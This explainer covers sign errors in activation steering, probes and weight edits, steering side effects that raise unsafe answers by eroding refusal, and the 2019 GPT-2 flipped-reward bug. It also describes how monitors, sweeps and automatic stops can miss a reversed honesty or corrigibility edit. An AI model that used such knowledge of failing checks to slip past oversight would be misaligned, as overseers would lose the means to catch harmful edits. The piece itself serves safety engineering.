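| Correlation in Qwen2.5-7B | Overlap with unsafe answers: −0.92 to −0.96 | Overlap with refusal: −0.11 |

The test prompts seem the most likely explanation. Five of Ong and colleagues' six prompt sets cover topics such as coding, creative writing and emotional support, where a model rarely has a reason to refuse. Their refusal grade also counts heavy caveats, so it can rise because a reply has become more elaborate. In Qwen2.5-7B, refusal was one of the behaviors most closely tied to the general pattern of elaborate and terse replies. Adversarial wording matters less than it might seem, because overlap also explained 61% to 92% of the variance when Li and colleagues used plainly worded requests.

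The choice of vectors may also matter. Nine points are few for a regression, and Li and colleagues used the same nine traits in every model, so their five strong results are not independent confirmations. Some of those traits overlap strongly with refusal in one direction or the other. Vectors for using analogies or writing punchy advertising copy may overlap with refusal so little that other influences determine the outcome.

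Both findings could then be correct. A large overlap suggests the model may handle harmful requests badly, but a small overlap doesn't rule that out. To test this, a team would have to run both sets of vectors on both sets of prompts.

Ong and colleagues propose a replacement for cosine similarity. They use unsteered text to learn how a change at the steered layer affects a later layer, then compare the predicted effect with vectors that measure each behavior at that later layer. Among the tenth of side effects it predicted to be largest, this method got the sign right in 68% to 78% of cases. Cosine similarity was correct in 66% to 75% of cases in its own top tenth, a difference within the margin of error. The new method ranked side effects better, but both methods got the sign wrong in at least a fifth of their largest predictions.

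### Separating the safety cost from the intended effect

Li and Kasneci (2026), who both worked on the refusal audit, have since found a way to remove most of the damage. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, they use gradient descent to search for the harmful part of a steering vector, rather than assuming that it lies along the known refusal direction. At each step they apply directional ablation to the steering vector, removing its component along one candidate direction. They then restore the vector to its original length and adjust the candidate direction to meet three aims. On harmful requests, the steered model should be at least as likely as the unsteered one to begin a refusal. On prompts about the intended trait, it should write much as it did with the original vector. On harmless requests, it shouldn't refuse more often than before.

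They tested vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness. The table gives the average share of unsafe answers at α = 1:

| Vector | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The cleaned vectors kept 88% to 113% of the original effect on the intended trait, depending on the model. Compared with the original vectors, they raised the refusal rate on harmless requests that sound dangerous by at most about 4 percentage points. The method also worked on kinds of adversarial wording that were not used in the search. However, each vector needs a separate search of about 90 minutes or more, and the method protects only refusal, not the dozens of other behaviors that a vector may change.

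The original vectors in this experiment also show that reversing the sign doesn't always reverse the side effect. In the two Qwen models, unsafe answers became more common when the vectors were added and mostly became rarer when they were subtracted. In Llama-3.1-8B, both signs made unsafe answers more common in several settings. Only 1.5% of that model's answers were unsafe before steering, so the rate had almost no room to fall. The figures are also averages over the three traits, so one vector may have increased unsafe answers when added and another when subtracted. The audit's slope would not have shown an increase at both signs, because effects of equal size at the two signs cancel out.

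Cleaning a vector doesn't protect against a sign error in its main effect. Li and Kasneci trained and tested at both signs, and the cleaned vectors could still increase or decrease the intended trait. A cleaned corrigibility vector applied with the wrong sign should therefore make a model less corrigible while the model still refuses harmful requests. A test that counted only unsafe answers would not detect the error.

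## Where can a sign error enter an edit, and how can it be caught?

Making and using a steering vector involves several choices of sign, often made by different people. The edit's direction depends on the product of these signs, so a single mistake reverses it. Two mistakes cancel, so fixing only one of them reverses an edit that had been working.

### From the examples to the running model

A team that wants to make a model more honest first decides which examples count as positive. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) made a vector that points toward honesty, while Kelkar and colleagues made one that points toward sycophancy. A team that used both vectors in one model would have to add the first and subtract the second, even though the two edits have much the same purpose.

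The next choice is the order of subtraction. Subtracting the honest average from the dishonest one gives −v instead of v. Edits to weights involve the same choice. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes a method that fine-tunes a model twice, once toward a behavior and once toward its opposite, and subtracts one set of weight changes from the other. Swapping the two sets reverses the sign of the result.

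If the team trains a probe instead, the sign depends on how it codes the labels. A common probe, logistic regression, computes

P(y = 1 | h) = σ(wᵀh + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The weights w point toward whichever class the team coded as 1. Because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), swapping the labels gives −w and −b, and the new probe classifies every example the same way as the old one. Accuracy therefore doesn't show which class w points toward. Someone who builds a lie detector will naturally code lies as 1, and a colleague who later adds its weights to "steer with the honesty probe" will push the model toward lying.

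The next step where a sign error can enter is setting the coefficient. The Python library mentioned earlier defaults to 1.0, which is right for an honesty vector. A sycophancy vector needs a negative coefficient, so forgetting to set one makes the model more sycophantic instead of less. The code that applies the vector can also subtract where it should add.

The score used to judge an edit also has a sign. Kelkar and colleagues measure sycophancy as the log probability of the sycophantic answer minus that of the other answer, so a negative change is an improvement. One of their charts shows improvement as positive bars and another shows it as bars to the left of zero, though both are correctly labeled. Someone who copied a number from one chart into a script written for the other could choose the wrong coefficient.

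The right sign may also change with the model, as it did for Kelkar and colleagues' Scientist and Contrarian vectors. In Herbster and colleagues' tests, an honesty vector from the original Llama-3.3-70B kept its sign in a version of the model fine-tuned on risky financial data. It raised that version's score on MASK, a test of whether models lie about what they know, from 46.2% to as much as 79.4%. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one vector and one round of fine-tuning, so the sign is still worth checking after an update.

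Ziegler and colleagues described a flipped sign in training code, so we can infer little from it about how often people make sign errors when steering.

### Methods that leave the sign open

Some methods don't determine the sign at all. Principal component analysis looks for a vector v that satisfies Cv = λv, where C is a matrix that summarizes how the data vary and λ is the variance along v. If v satisfies the equation, so does −v:

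C(−v) = −Cv = −λv = λ(−v)

For paired examples, the simplest version of C is the average of dᵢdᵢᵀ, where dᵢ is the difference between the two activations in pair i. If the differences are (2, 1) and (2, −1), C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying C by (1, 0) gives (4, 0), and multiplying it by (−1, 0) gives (−4, 0), so λ is 4 for both directions. Subtracting in the wrong order changes dᵢ to −dᵢ, but C stays the same because (−dᵢ)(−dᵢ)ᵀ equals dᵢdᵢᵀ. C therefore can't be used to tell which example in each pair was honest.

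Other fields have long had this problem. *A tutorial on generalized eigendecomposition for denoising, contrast enhancement, and dimension reduction* (2021), written for researchers who record the brain's electrical activity, warns that a response known to be a peak can come out as a trough. It gives two remedies. One is to flip the vector, if necessary, so that its largest entry is positive. The other is to flip any person's result that correlates negatively with the group average.

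The first remedy, making the largest entry positive, gives a steering vector a repeatable sign, but the vector could still point toward dishonesty. The second, matching each layer's sign to the majority, would help a researcher who steers several layers, because each layer has its own principal component with an arbitrary sign. If two of eight layers have the wrong sign, they partly cancel the other six, and the edit looks weak rather than reversed. Matching the signs would fix that, but if the majority were wrong, it would turn a weak edit into a fully reversed one. Only examples labeled honest and dishonest can settle the sign, and EasySteer uses such examples to choose it.

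Trained methods can have the same problem. In AntiPaSTO, which sign makes the model more honest depends on the random seed, the number that fixes the starting point of training, so Clark has to determine it after training. A team that reruns the same code on the same data with a different seed can get an edit with the opposite sign. If the team keeps the old coefficient, the new edit will make the model less honest.

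### When adding the unwanted vector is correct

In preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues introduced with their persona vectors, the correct sign looks like a mistake. They add the vector for an unwanted trait, such as evil, while fine-tuning a model on data that might teach it that trait, then remove the vector before anyone uses the model. During training, the vector supplies the shift toward the trait that would help the model fit the data, which puts less pressure on the weights to produce that shift.

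An invented case shows how the sign matters. Say that a model's replies average 1 along the evil vector, that the fine-tuning data call for an average of 5, and that training fits the data exactly by moving the model along this one direction:

| Added during training | Average during training | Average after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 5 |
| +4 (intended) | 5 | 1 |
| −4 (sign error) | 5 | 9 |

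If the sign is wrong, the weights have to compensate for the subtracted vector as well as fit the data, so the model ends up worse than it would have without protection. Real training wouldn't compensate exactly, but the error should be in the same direction.

A careful reviewer could cause this error by assuming that a line of code that adds an evil vector is a bug and changing the sign. She might not notice the mistake from the training curves, because the average is 5 in all three cases while the vector is in place (middle column). The difference appears only when someone tests the model without the vector. Forgetting to remove the vector is a separate error, which would leave the model running at 1 + 4 = 5, as if the team had never used preventative steering.

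### Weight edits that push both ways

A steering vector added to every token has the same sign throughout, but some weight edits push along a fixed direction with a sign that changes from token to token. A much-discussed example of such an edit appeared in November 2026.

Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, asked GPT-6 Astra to make a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics without using gradients. The model often got stuck repeating the same few lines. Astra changed 0.016% of the model's weights, and the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Takehi and colleagues presented this as a new way to program networks. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, showed that the edit is a form of activation steering that pushes activations along a fixed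 direction, with a strength that depends linearly on the current activations.

Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, sets out the arithmetic. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, one productive and one looping in each pair, and subtracted the average productive activation from the average looping one. Scaled to length 1, the difference is the loop direction v. Each MLP ends with a matrix W that multiplies a list of numbers x and adds the result to the residual stream. That result is a sum of W's columns wⱼ, each multiplied by its own xⱼ. Astra's edit changes a column to

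wⱼ′ = wⱼ − α(vᵀwⱼ)v

At α = 1, the column no longer writes anything along v, which is directional ablation applied to the weights. At α = 6, Astra's final choice, a column that wrote +a along v now writes −5a. The edit adds v sᵀ to the matrix, where sⱼ = −α(vᵀwⱼ) for edited columns and 0 for the rest, so at each token it adds (s·x)v to the residual stream.

The sign of the push is the sign of s·x. Suppose that two edited columns originally wrote 1 and 0.5 along v, so that s = (−6, −3):

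- On a token with x = (1, 1), s·x = −9, and the edit pushes away from looping.
- On a token with x = (1, −3), s·x = −6 + 9 = 3, and the edit pushes toward looping.

Before the edit, the columns pushed toward looping on the first token and slightly away from it on the second. The edit multiplies their total along v by −5 in both cases, which reverses the push on each token. So the claim that the edit steers away from looping holds only for typical tokens. Someone who checked one token of the second kind might conclude that the sign was wrong and reverse an edit that works.

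If v itself has the wrong sign, the formula still gives the same edited column, because it contains v twice and the two minus signs cancel. When Astra applied the formula to every column in two layers, accuracy on training problems rose from about 9% to 33% at α = 1 and to 48% at α = 3, and these edits would have been identical with −v. The best result, 55%, came from editing only the 64 columns in each layer that wrote the most along v on looping text. The sign of v matters for this selection if columns are ranked by signed value rather than magnitude. Reversing v would then select the columns that did the most to prevent looping, and editing them with α = 6 would make them promote it.

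Astra's search for s took about 8 hours. Barry replaced it with a linear program, which minimizes a quantity under linear constraints. The program finds the s with the smallest sum of absolute values for which s·x is at most −δ on looping tokens and within ±ε of zero on productive ones. The resulting edit matched Astra's while changing about an eighth as many weights. But v doesn't appear in the constraints, so they would still be satisfied if v were reversed, and the edit would then push looping tokens further into their loops by at least δ.

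Wang and colleagues instead trained s, which they call a sensing vector, and improved on Astra's edit. The signs of v and s are correct only relative to each other, since (−v)(−s)ᵀ = v sᵀ, so the two vectors have to be kept together. A programmer who standardizes one vector's file by making its largest entry positive may reverse the edit.

A weight edit can also have a stable sign. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, fine-tuned between 140 and 139,750 weights of the same Qwen model. The model's MATH-500 score, with a limit of 4,096 tokens, rose from 15.4% to between 39.0% and 45.5%. Training concentrated the change on inputs that hardly vary from token to token. If x is nearly constant, so is s·x, and the edit acts as a fixed added vector. Syed confirmed this by matching the accuracy of such an edit with three fixed vectors added to the unedited model. A researcher therefore has to measure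 s·x on many kinds of text before assigning a sign to a weight edit.

### The same mistake in five kinds of edit

The damage from a reversed v depends on the operation that uses it. The next table applies five operations to h = (3, 4), first with v = (1, 0) and then with v = (−1, 0), leaving every other setting unchanged:

| Operation | Correct v | Reversed v |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, α = 2 | (5, 4) | (1, 4) |
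| Directional ablation | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| Floor rule, threshold 4 | (4, 4) | (−4, 4) |
| Target rule, boundary 4, target 6 | (6, 4) | (−6, 4) |
| Mirror rule, boundary 4 | (5, 4) | (−11, 4) |

If the sign of v is flipped, adding it pushes the activation equally far in the opposite direction. Ablation gives the same result with either sign, but a programmer can still introduce an error by typing a plus for the minus in h − (vᵀh)v. This doubles the component instead of removing it, giving (6, 4) in the earlier example. Ablation also can't replace an honesty edit, because it removes the component whether it was high or low.

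The floor rule raises the activation's component along v to a threshold if it is lower. With the correct v, the component is 3 and the rule adds 1. With v reversed, the component is −3, so the rule pushes the activation by 7 in the wrong direction. More generally, a floor of τ along −v is a ceiling of −τ along v. The reversed rule therefore moves an activation further the higher its component along the correct v. For example, it pushes (5, 4), which the correct rule leaves alone, by 9, so that it also ends up at (−4, 4).

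*The Assistant Axis* (Lu et al., 2026) uses this rule to keep a model close to its usual assistant character. The axis is a direction that distinguishes that character from others the model can play. The rule sets a minimum for the component along this axis, raising it if it is below the threshold and otherwise leaving it unchanged. The paper calls the method activation capping, but a cap is normally a maximum, so a programmer who worked from the name alone could mistakenly limit how assistant-like the model can be.

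Lu and colleagues set the threshold at the 25th percentile of the components in 912,000 samples, in which the models acted as the assistant or as someone else. A sign error does less damage, but is harder to notice, if it enters before the threshold is calculated. For example, five samples with components of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 have a 25th percentile of 2. If the team reverses v after calculating the threshold, the rule lowers all five components to −2 along the original v. If the team reverses v before calculating it, the components become 0, −2, −4, −6 and −8, and their 25th percentile is −6. A floor of −6 along −v is a ceiling of 6 along v, so the rule only lowers the 8 to 6.

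The last two rows of the table come from Herbster and colleagues, who apply their honesty vector selectively. They gave Llama-3.3-70B scenarios in which it had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asked about it. One version of the prompt told the model to report truthfully and another told it to deflect. Herbster and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the two sets of replies and scaled its weights to length 1, which gives v. They also took from it the boundary m between honest and dishonest activations. If a token's component ρ = vᵀh is at or above m, the rules do nothing. If it is below m, they change the activation as follows:

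- The target rule moves the component to a chosen value t, giving h + (t − ρ)v.
- The mirror rule reflects the component across the boundary, giving h + 2α(m − ρ)v. The table uses α = 1.

The target rule raised the model's MASK score from 53.6% to 81.2%, and the mirror rule raised it to 75.5%. The mirror rule did the least damage to general ability, because it barely moves tokens just below the boundary. But the arithmetic in the table suggests that it makes the largest change of the five rules when v is reversed. It moves tokens more the further they are from the boundary, and reversing v puts an honest token far on the wrong side. The activation (5, 4), which the rule leaves unchanged when v is correct, would move by 18.

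Pushes this large would probably turn the text into gibberish, and someone would notice. Swapped labels are harder to notice. Suppose honest activations average 5 along the first coordinate and dishonest ones average 3, with a standard deviation of 1 and a boundary at 4. Herbster and colleagues set the target at the positive average plus α standard deviations, which is 6 when α = 1. If the team swaps the labels before training the classifier, it gets v = (−1, 0), a boundary of −4 and a target of −3 + 1 = −2. The dishonest activation (3, 4) now has a component of −3, which is above the boundary, so the rule doesn't change it. The honest activation (5, 4) has a component of −5, so the rule moves it to (2, 4). This push of 3 is as large as the intended one, but it makes honest tokens dishonest.

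For plain addition, Herbster and colleagues multiply v by the honest average minus the dishonest average, both measured along v. This scaling happens to correct a reversed vector, provided the labels are right and the team measures the averages after the reversal. For example, if v is reversed to (−1, 0), the averages are −5 and −3, their difference is −2, and −2 × (−1, 0) = (2, 0), which points toward honesty again. If the error comes from swapped labels, the difference is −3 − (−5) = 2 and the result is (−2, 0), which still points away from honesty.

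### Which errors would each check miss?

The most direct check is to run the model at positive and negative coefficients and see which sign has the intended effect. Kelkar and colleagues did this with eight nonzero coefficients on each model, from −5000 to 5000 on Gemma and from −500 to 500 on Qwen, and chose a coefficient for each vector using half of the questions. Such a sweep would catch swapped labels, subtraction in the wrong order, an arbitrary sign from principal components and a model that needs the opposite sign. It wouldn't catch a mistake someone makes later when copying the coefficient into the deployed system, and it would choose the worse sign if the script treated a higher sycophancy score as better.

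A sweep needs random vectors for comparison. On Qwen, random vectors at a coefficient of −200 changed the sycophancy score by −1.10 on average, so a vector can seem to have the right sign when a random one would have moved the score the same way. The score also didn't always rise or fall steadily across the full sweeps, so a vector that lowers it at one coefficient may raise it at another. A team should test the exact coefficient it plans to use.

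Held-out behavioral tests, which use questions that played no part in making or tuning the vector, can cover the whole chain if the team runs them on the finished system. A small test can catch a serious reversal. If a correct edit gives 94% honest replies, a reversed one gives 60%, and the team requires at least 18 honest replies out of 20, the correct edit passes about 88% of the time and the reversed one about 0.4%. Detecting small effects takes far more questions. The tests also find errors only in the traits they measure, so a test of harmful requests would miss a reversed corrigibility vector. An average score would hide inputs on which the edit has the opposite effect.

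Repeating a data split with different seeds can put the same question in the tuning set of one repeat and the test set of another. When Kelkar and colleagues did this, 18 to 22 of the 150 test questions in each repeat were also used for tuning in another. The overlap is unlikely to reverse a strong effect, but it makes a weak one look more certain than it is.

Monitoring projections, the activations' components along v, takes less work because nobody has to grade text. But the monitor may load the same reversed vector as the edit and miss the error. With v stored as (−1, 0) and α = 2, the activation (3, 4) becomes (1, 4), and its component along the stored vector rises from −3 to −1, the planned increase of 2. The monitor therefore needs an independent reference, such as a few hand-labeled honest and dishonest texts kept apart from the training data. If the honest texts don't score higher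 than the dishonest ones along the stored v, something is wrong. Running the same texts through the deployed code and checking that the activations move toward the honest ones would also catch a wrong coefficient, though neither check shows what the model will write.

For a floor rule, a team can also count how often the rule acts. About a quarter of Lu and colleagues' samples lie below their threshold, so if the rule suddenly changed almost every token, that would suggest the vector was reversed after calibration. The count wouldn't catch a vector reversed before calibration, because the rule would still act on about a quarter of the samples. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compares a model's average default activation in each language with the English threshold, layer by layer, and finds that thresholds set in English don't transfer to other languages.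 A rule with the correct sign could therefore act far too often when users switch language, causing a false alarm.

An automatic stop halts a system when a measurement crosses a limit, so its usefulness depends on what is measured. A limit on incoherent text would catch the large pushes from a reversed mirror rule but not the fluent falsehoods that Luikham got from Llama, and a limit on harmful replies would miss a model that had only become more sycophantic. The stop can have its own sign error. If it should act when honesty is below 80 but receives a score for dishonesty, it will do nothing useful. An automatic stop also acts only after the model has produced some bad output. The team can then stop adding a vector, but to undo preventative steering or a weight edit it needs a saved copy of the earlier weights. After their own sign error, OpenAI's researchers proposed a manual stop that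 would let anyone rating the model's texts halt a training process that was going wrong.

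## Is a reversed steering vector like the 2019 GPT-2 reward bug?

At the last step of the network, reversing a steering vector and reversing a reward change the probabilities of the next token by the same formula. But the reward bug reversed a training process, so every update moved GPT-2 further toward text that people disliked, while a steering vector gives the same push however bad the output is.

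### The incident

In 2019, OpenAI researchers trained a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters to continue passages from books in a cheerful style. They gave it excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens and had it write 24 more. Labelers hired through Scale AI judged the continuations, and the researchers told them to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even if its attitude was positive. The researchers used these judgments to train a reward model, a second network that predicts how much people will like a text. They then used reinforcement learning to make GPT-2 write continuations with higher predicted scores.

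*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* reports that refactoring the code, or reorganizing it without intending to change what it does, introduced a bug that flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its original distribution over text. GPT-2 quickly learned to continue every passage, however innocuous, with sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep during the training run and noticed the problem only after the run had finished. OpenAI's post announcing the research, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), describes the bug in nearly the same words. Neither account shows the faulty code.

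Both accounts mention "very low ratings", but labelers in the published experiments picked the best of four continuations rather than rating them. In an earlier version of the system, labelers gave ratings from 1 to 10, so the bug may date from that version.

### Why GPT-2 still wrote fluently

With the correct signs, training maximizes

E[r(y)] − β KL(π, ρ)

Here y is a continuation, r(y) is its reward, ρ is the original model and π is the model in training. KL(π, ρ) is the average of log(π(y)/ρ(y)) over the continuations that π generates. It is zero if the two models are identical and grows as they diverge. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty for this divergence.

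Each term can have the right sign or the wrong one:

| Reward term | KL term | Text that training favors | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | − | Liked and natural | Fluent, cheerful text |
| + | + | Liked and unnatural | Gibberish |
| − | + | Disliked and unnatural | Gibberish |
| − | − | Disliked and natural | Fluent, explicit text |

The KL term determines whether the model writes fluent text or gibberish because it can become far larger than the reward. Suppose the original GPT-2 gives a certain string of 24 random words a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A model that writes only this string has a KL of about 230, so at β = 0.5 the KL term subtracts 115 points if its sign is correct and adds 115 if its sign is wrong. Ziegler and colleagues scaled the rewards to have a standard deviation of 1 on the original model's texts, so few texts could gain or lose nearly that much through the reward.

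Removing the penalty ruined the text even when the reward had the right sign. In the samples Ziegler and colleagues print from such a run, GPT-2 continued every passage with the same words: "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily easily!"

The bug's result matches the last row of the table, but the published description seems at first to fit the row above it, where both terms have the wrong sign. The likeliest explanation, which is a reconstruction, turns on the word "reward". Ziegler and colleagues combine the two terms into one modified reward:

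R(y) = r(y) − β log(π(y)/ρ(y))

Flipping the sign of R reverses both the human judgments and the KL penalty, which would explain their remark that flipping the reward usually produces incoherent text. If the bug also flipped the KL penalty inside R, the two flips of that penalty would have canceled, leaving only the human judgments reversed.

What we know of the released code fits this account. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), which reproduced the results on style, explains that the code adds a KL term for each token to the reward model's score and trains on the sum. An extra minus sign in front of that sum would reverse both terms. We can only guess at the mechanism, but a single mistake could cause both flips if, for example, a shared function returned its input with the wrong sign and the code applied it to the KL term and then to the sum.

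Minus signs are easy to omit here, even in published work. Hugging Face's worked example adds β times the KL term to the score, which would reward drift, although the accompanying text says the term discourages it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* gives the reward model's loss without a minus sign, so minimizing the formula as printed would train the reward model to give low scores to the continuations people chose.

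That last mistake would reverse r alone and leave the KL penalty intact, so it would produce fluent text that r would normally score lowest. Some current designs make this outcome easier to reach than it was in 2019. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes systems that put the KL term inside the reward from those that treat it as a separate loss. With a separate loss, flipping the whole reward doesn't change the penalty, so one error is enough to cause this. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* gives the current example of open-instruct, training code that applies the KL penalty directly in the loss with a fixed β of 0.05. The lecture adds that many recipes for training reasoning have no KL term. In those recipes, a flipped reward would favor wrong answers, with no penalty to keep them readable.

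Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during their sentiment training. Whenever the KL was above a target of 10 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms), the code raised β by up to 2% per update. If the KL term has the wrong sign, this adjustment makes the drift worse, because a larger β then rewards drift more. If the faulty run used the same adjustment, the double flip let the adjustment work as designed, which helped keep the explicit text fluent.

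### How a flipped reward favors rare text

For any reward, we can write down the distribution that maximizes the objective:

π*(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore reweights the original model, multiplying the probability of each text by exp(r(y)/β). A short proof in *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) rewrites the objective, in the notation used here, as

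β log Z − β KL(π, π*)

The first part doesn't depend on π. The KL in the second part is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique best distribution.

An invented example has three possible continuations and β = 0.5:

| Continuation | Original probability | Reward | After training, correct sign | After training, flipped sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 90% | 0 | 14% | 3.9% |
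| Cheerful | 9.9% | +2 | 86% | 0.008% |
| Explicit | 0.1% | −5 | Under 0.000001% | 96% |

With the correct sign, the cheerful text's weight is 0.099 × e⁴, or about 5.4, compared with 0.9 for the neutral text. With the flipped sign, the explicit text's weight is 0.001 × e¹⁰, or about 22. The flipped sign makes the explicit text about 24 times more common than the neutral text, when it was originally 900 times rarer.

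In general, the more harshly a reward penalizes something, the more strongly a flipped sign promotes it. If the labelers' judgments had given explicit text a reward of −2 instead of −5, the flipped sign would have raised its share only to 5.7%. Explicit text became common despite being rare at first because OpenAI had instructed labelers to rate it as strongly negative.

The KL target also shows how rare the favored text could have been. If the original model writes some kind of text with probability p, a model that writes nothing else has a KL divergence from the original of at least log(1/p). With a target of ten nats, the trained model could therefore always write a kind of text that the original GPT-2 would have produced only once in about 22,000 continuations.

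The formula describes the optimum that training moves toward, but a real run may stop before reaching it. In tests on a smaller GPT-2 with the correct signs, Ziegler and colleagues found a significant gap between their trained models and the optimum after two million continuations. More training largely closed the gap.

### The same formula at the last layer

As in Park and colleagues' account of the last layer, the probability of token y is proportional to exp(u_y·h), where h is the final activation and u_y is the row for y in the model's output matrix. (Some models also add a constant for each token.) Now suppose a researcher adds αv to h just before this matrix:

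exp(u_y·(h + αv)) = exp(u_y·h) × exp(α u_y·v)

The new probability of each token is its old probability times exp(α u_y·v), up to normalization. This is the formula for π* with u_y·v in place of the reward and α in place of 1/β. Reversing the sign of α has the same effect on the next token as reversing the sign of a reward.

Suppose the three continuations in the example above are single tokens, with u_y·v equal to 0, 2 and −5. The steered probabilities then match the correct-sign column at α = 2 and the flipped-sign column at α = −2.

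*EMO* (2026) shows that in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the best next-token distribution for a fixed preceding text is also the original distribution multiplied by an exponential. The paper adds that this does not describe every update that reinforcement learning makes to a network's weights.

A safety check that measured only how far light steering had moved a model couldn't tell which way it had moved. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a small push at the last layer, the KL from the original model is about half the variance of α u_y·v across tokens. This variance is proportional to α², so it is the same for α and −α. In the example, coefficients of 0.1 and −0.1 both move the distribution by about 0.002 nats. The distances differ for larger pushes, with coefficients of 2 and −2 moving the distribution by 1.6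 and 6.5 nats.

### Where the likeness stops

A steering vector can't imitate every reward, even at the last layer. The GPT-2 model in the incident had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens but only 1,280 numbers in each activation, so a vector has far too few numbers to set an independent reward for each token. Even when Entesari and colleagues let the vector vary with position in the text, steering generally can't reach π*.

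A reward for a whole text also depends on what can follow each word. Suppose a continuation can begin with word A or word B, which are equally likely and equally harmless. Every ending after A is neutral, but 1% of the endings after B are explicit. With the flipped reward from the example, A has a weight of 1 and B has an average weight of 0.99 + 0.01 × e¹⁰, or about 221, so the optimal model begins with B 99.5% of the time. A vector at the last layer would favor B only if B's row of the output matrix happened to lie along the vector.

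Most steering is done earlier in the network, where the exact formula no longer holds. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) treats the layers after the steered one as a nonlinear function of the activation, so reversing the vector won't necessarily produce the exact opposite of the intended change.

Yet vectors added in earlier layers can reproduce much of what reward training does. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, took models that reinforcement learning had improved on tasks such as mathematics and coding. They froze the original models and trained one fixed vector for each of several layers to imitate the improved versions. On most tasks, the vectors recovered over 85% of the improvement. They worked well in the lower and middle layers but poorly near the output, the only place where the formula is exact. Cai and colleagues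 suggest that a vector added late passes through too few nonlinear layers to have different effects in different contexts. Letting the vector's strength vary from token to token improved the results in the late layers.

So the resemblance between steering and reward training goes beyond the formula, but Cai and colleagues had to train their vectors. A difference-in-means vector comes from a single averaging step, and its negative direction depends on the examples the researcher chose. If she had subtracted the average activation for gloomy continuations from the average for cheerful ones, reversing the vector should have made GPT-2 gloomy at most, and earlier sections showed that the effect is often weaker.

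The faulty training run had no such limit. It could push GPT-2 toward explicit text even though such text isn't the opposite of cheerful text and nobody had to supply it as a negative example. GPT-2 only had to write some by chance and get a low score for it. The reversed update then made explicit text more likely, so the next update had more of it to reinforce. A run of two million continuations in batches of 1,024, as in the published experiments, includes nearly 2,000 of these rounds.

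Some steering methods do include a search. Entesari and colleagues' method improves its vectors while answering a prompt, using the rewards of 256 or 1,024 trial replies, and returns the highest-scoring reply it found. A separate penalty keeps the steered model close to the original. If a programmer flipped the sign of the reward, the method would search for fluent, low-scoring replies and return the lowest-scoring one. This would repeat the 2019 bug for a single prompt, without changing the model's weights.

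### Comparing the reward bug with three kinds of edit

How closely a reversed edit resembles the reward bug depends on when and where a team applies it:

| | Reward bug | Activation steering | Steering during training | Permanent weight edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What keeps the text fluent | KL penalty | Moderate coefficient | Fine-tuning data | Moderate size of edit |
| What limits the push | β or the KL target | Coefficient | Data and size of vector | Size of edit |
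| Does optimization amplify the error? | Yes | Not with a fixed vector | Yes, within limits | Not after the edit |
| Does it persist in the weights? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| What would reveal it? | Almost any sample | A test of the trait | A test without the vector | A test of the trait |
| How can a team undo it? | Restore earlier weights | Stop adding the vector | Restore earlier weights and retrain | Restore earlier weights |

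Activation steering differs most from the reward bug, but a vector can evidently change the next token about as much as reward training did. Reward training's target of 10 nats over 24 tokens comes to about 0.4 nats per token. In one test by Entesari and colleagues, steering with their penalty moved a small model by 47.5 nats over replies of up to 512 tokens, while a rival method moved it by 303.9. If every reply had reached the limit, these totals would come to 0.09 and 0.6 nats per token. The comparison is rough, because they measured the divergence on text that the unsteered model had written.

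The larger difference is that a KL target limits how far training moves the model, whatever the sign of the reward. Testing a steering coefficient only with the intended sign gives no such protection, because the same coefficient with the opposite sign may move the model much further, as it did in the example. However, steering too strongly often produces gibberish, which is easy to notice, and the team can remove the vector immediately.

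A reversed vector can also be harder to spot than the reward bug was. Anyone who read a few of GPT-2's continuations would have known something was wrong. A model with a reversed honesty vector may write plausible falsehoods, which a tester would notice only by checking the facts.

Steering during training most resembles the reward bug, because optimization turns the wrong sign into a change in the weights. A sign error in preventative steering leaves the model with more of the unwanted trait, but the damage is limited because fitting the data requires no further compensation once the weights have offset the subtracted vector. With a flipped reward, the data set no such limit, so only the KL penalty or the end of the run does.

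Training can also change a vector without changing the model's weights, as Cai and colleagues did. If a team trained vectors to imitate a model with a reversed reward, the vectors would probably reproduce much of that model's bad behavior. Optimization would have amplified the error, but the team could still remove it by deleting the vectors.

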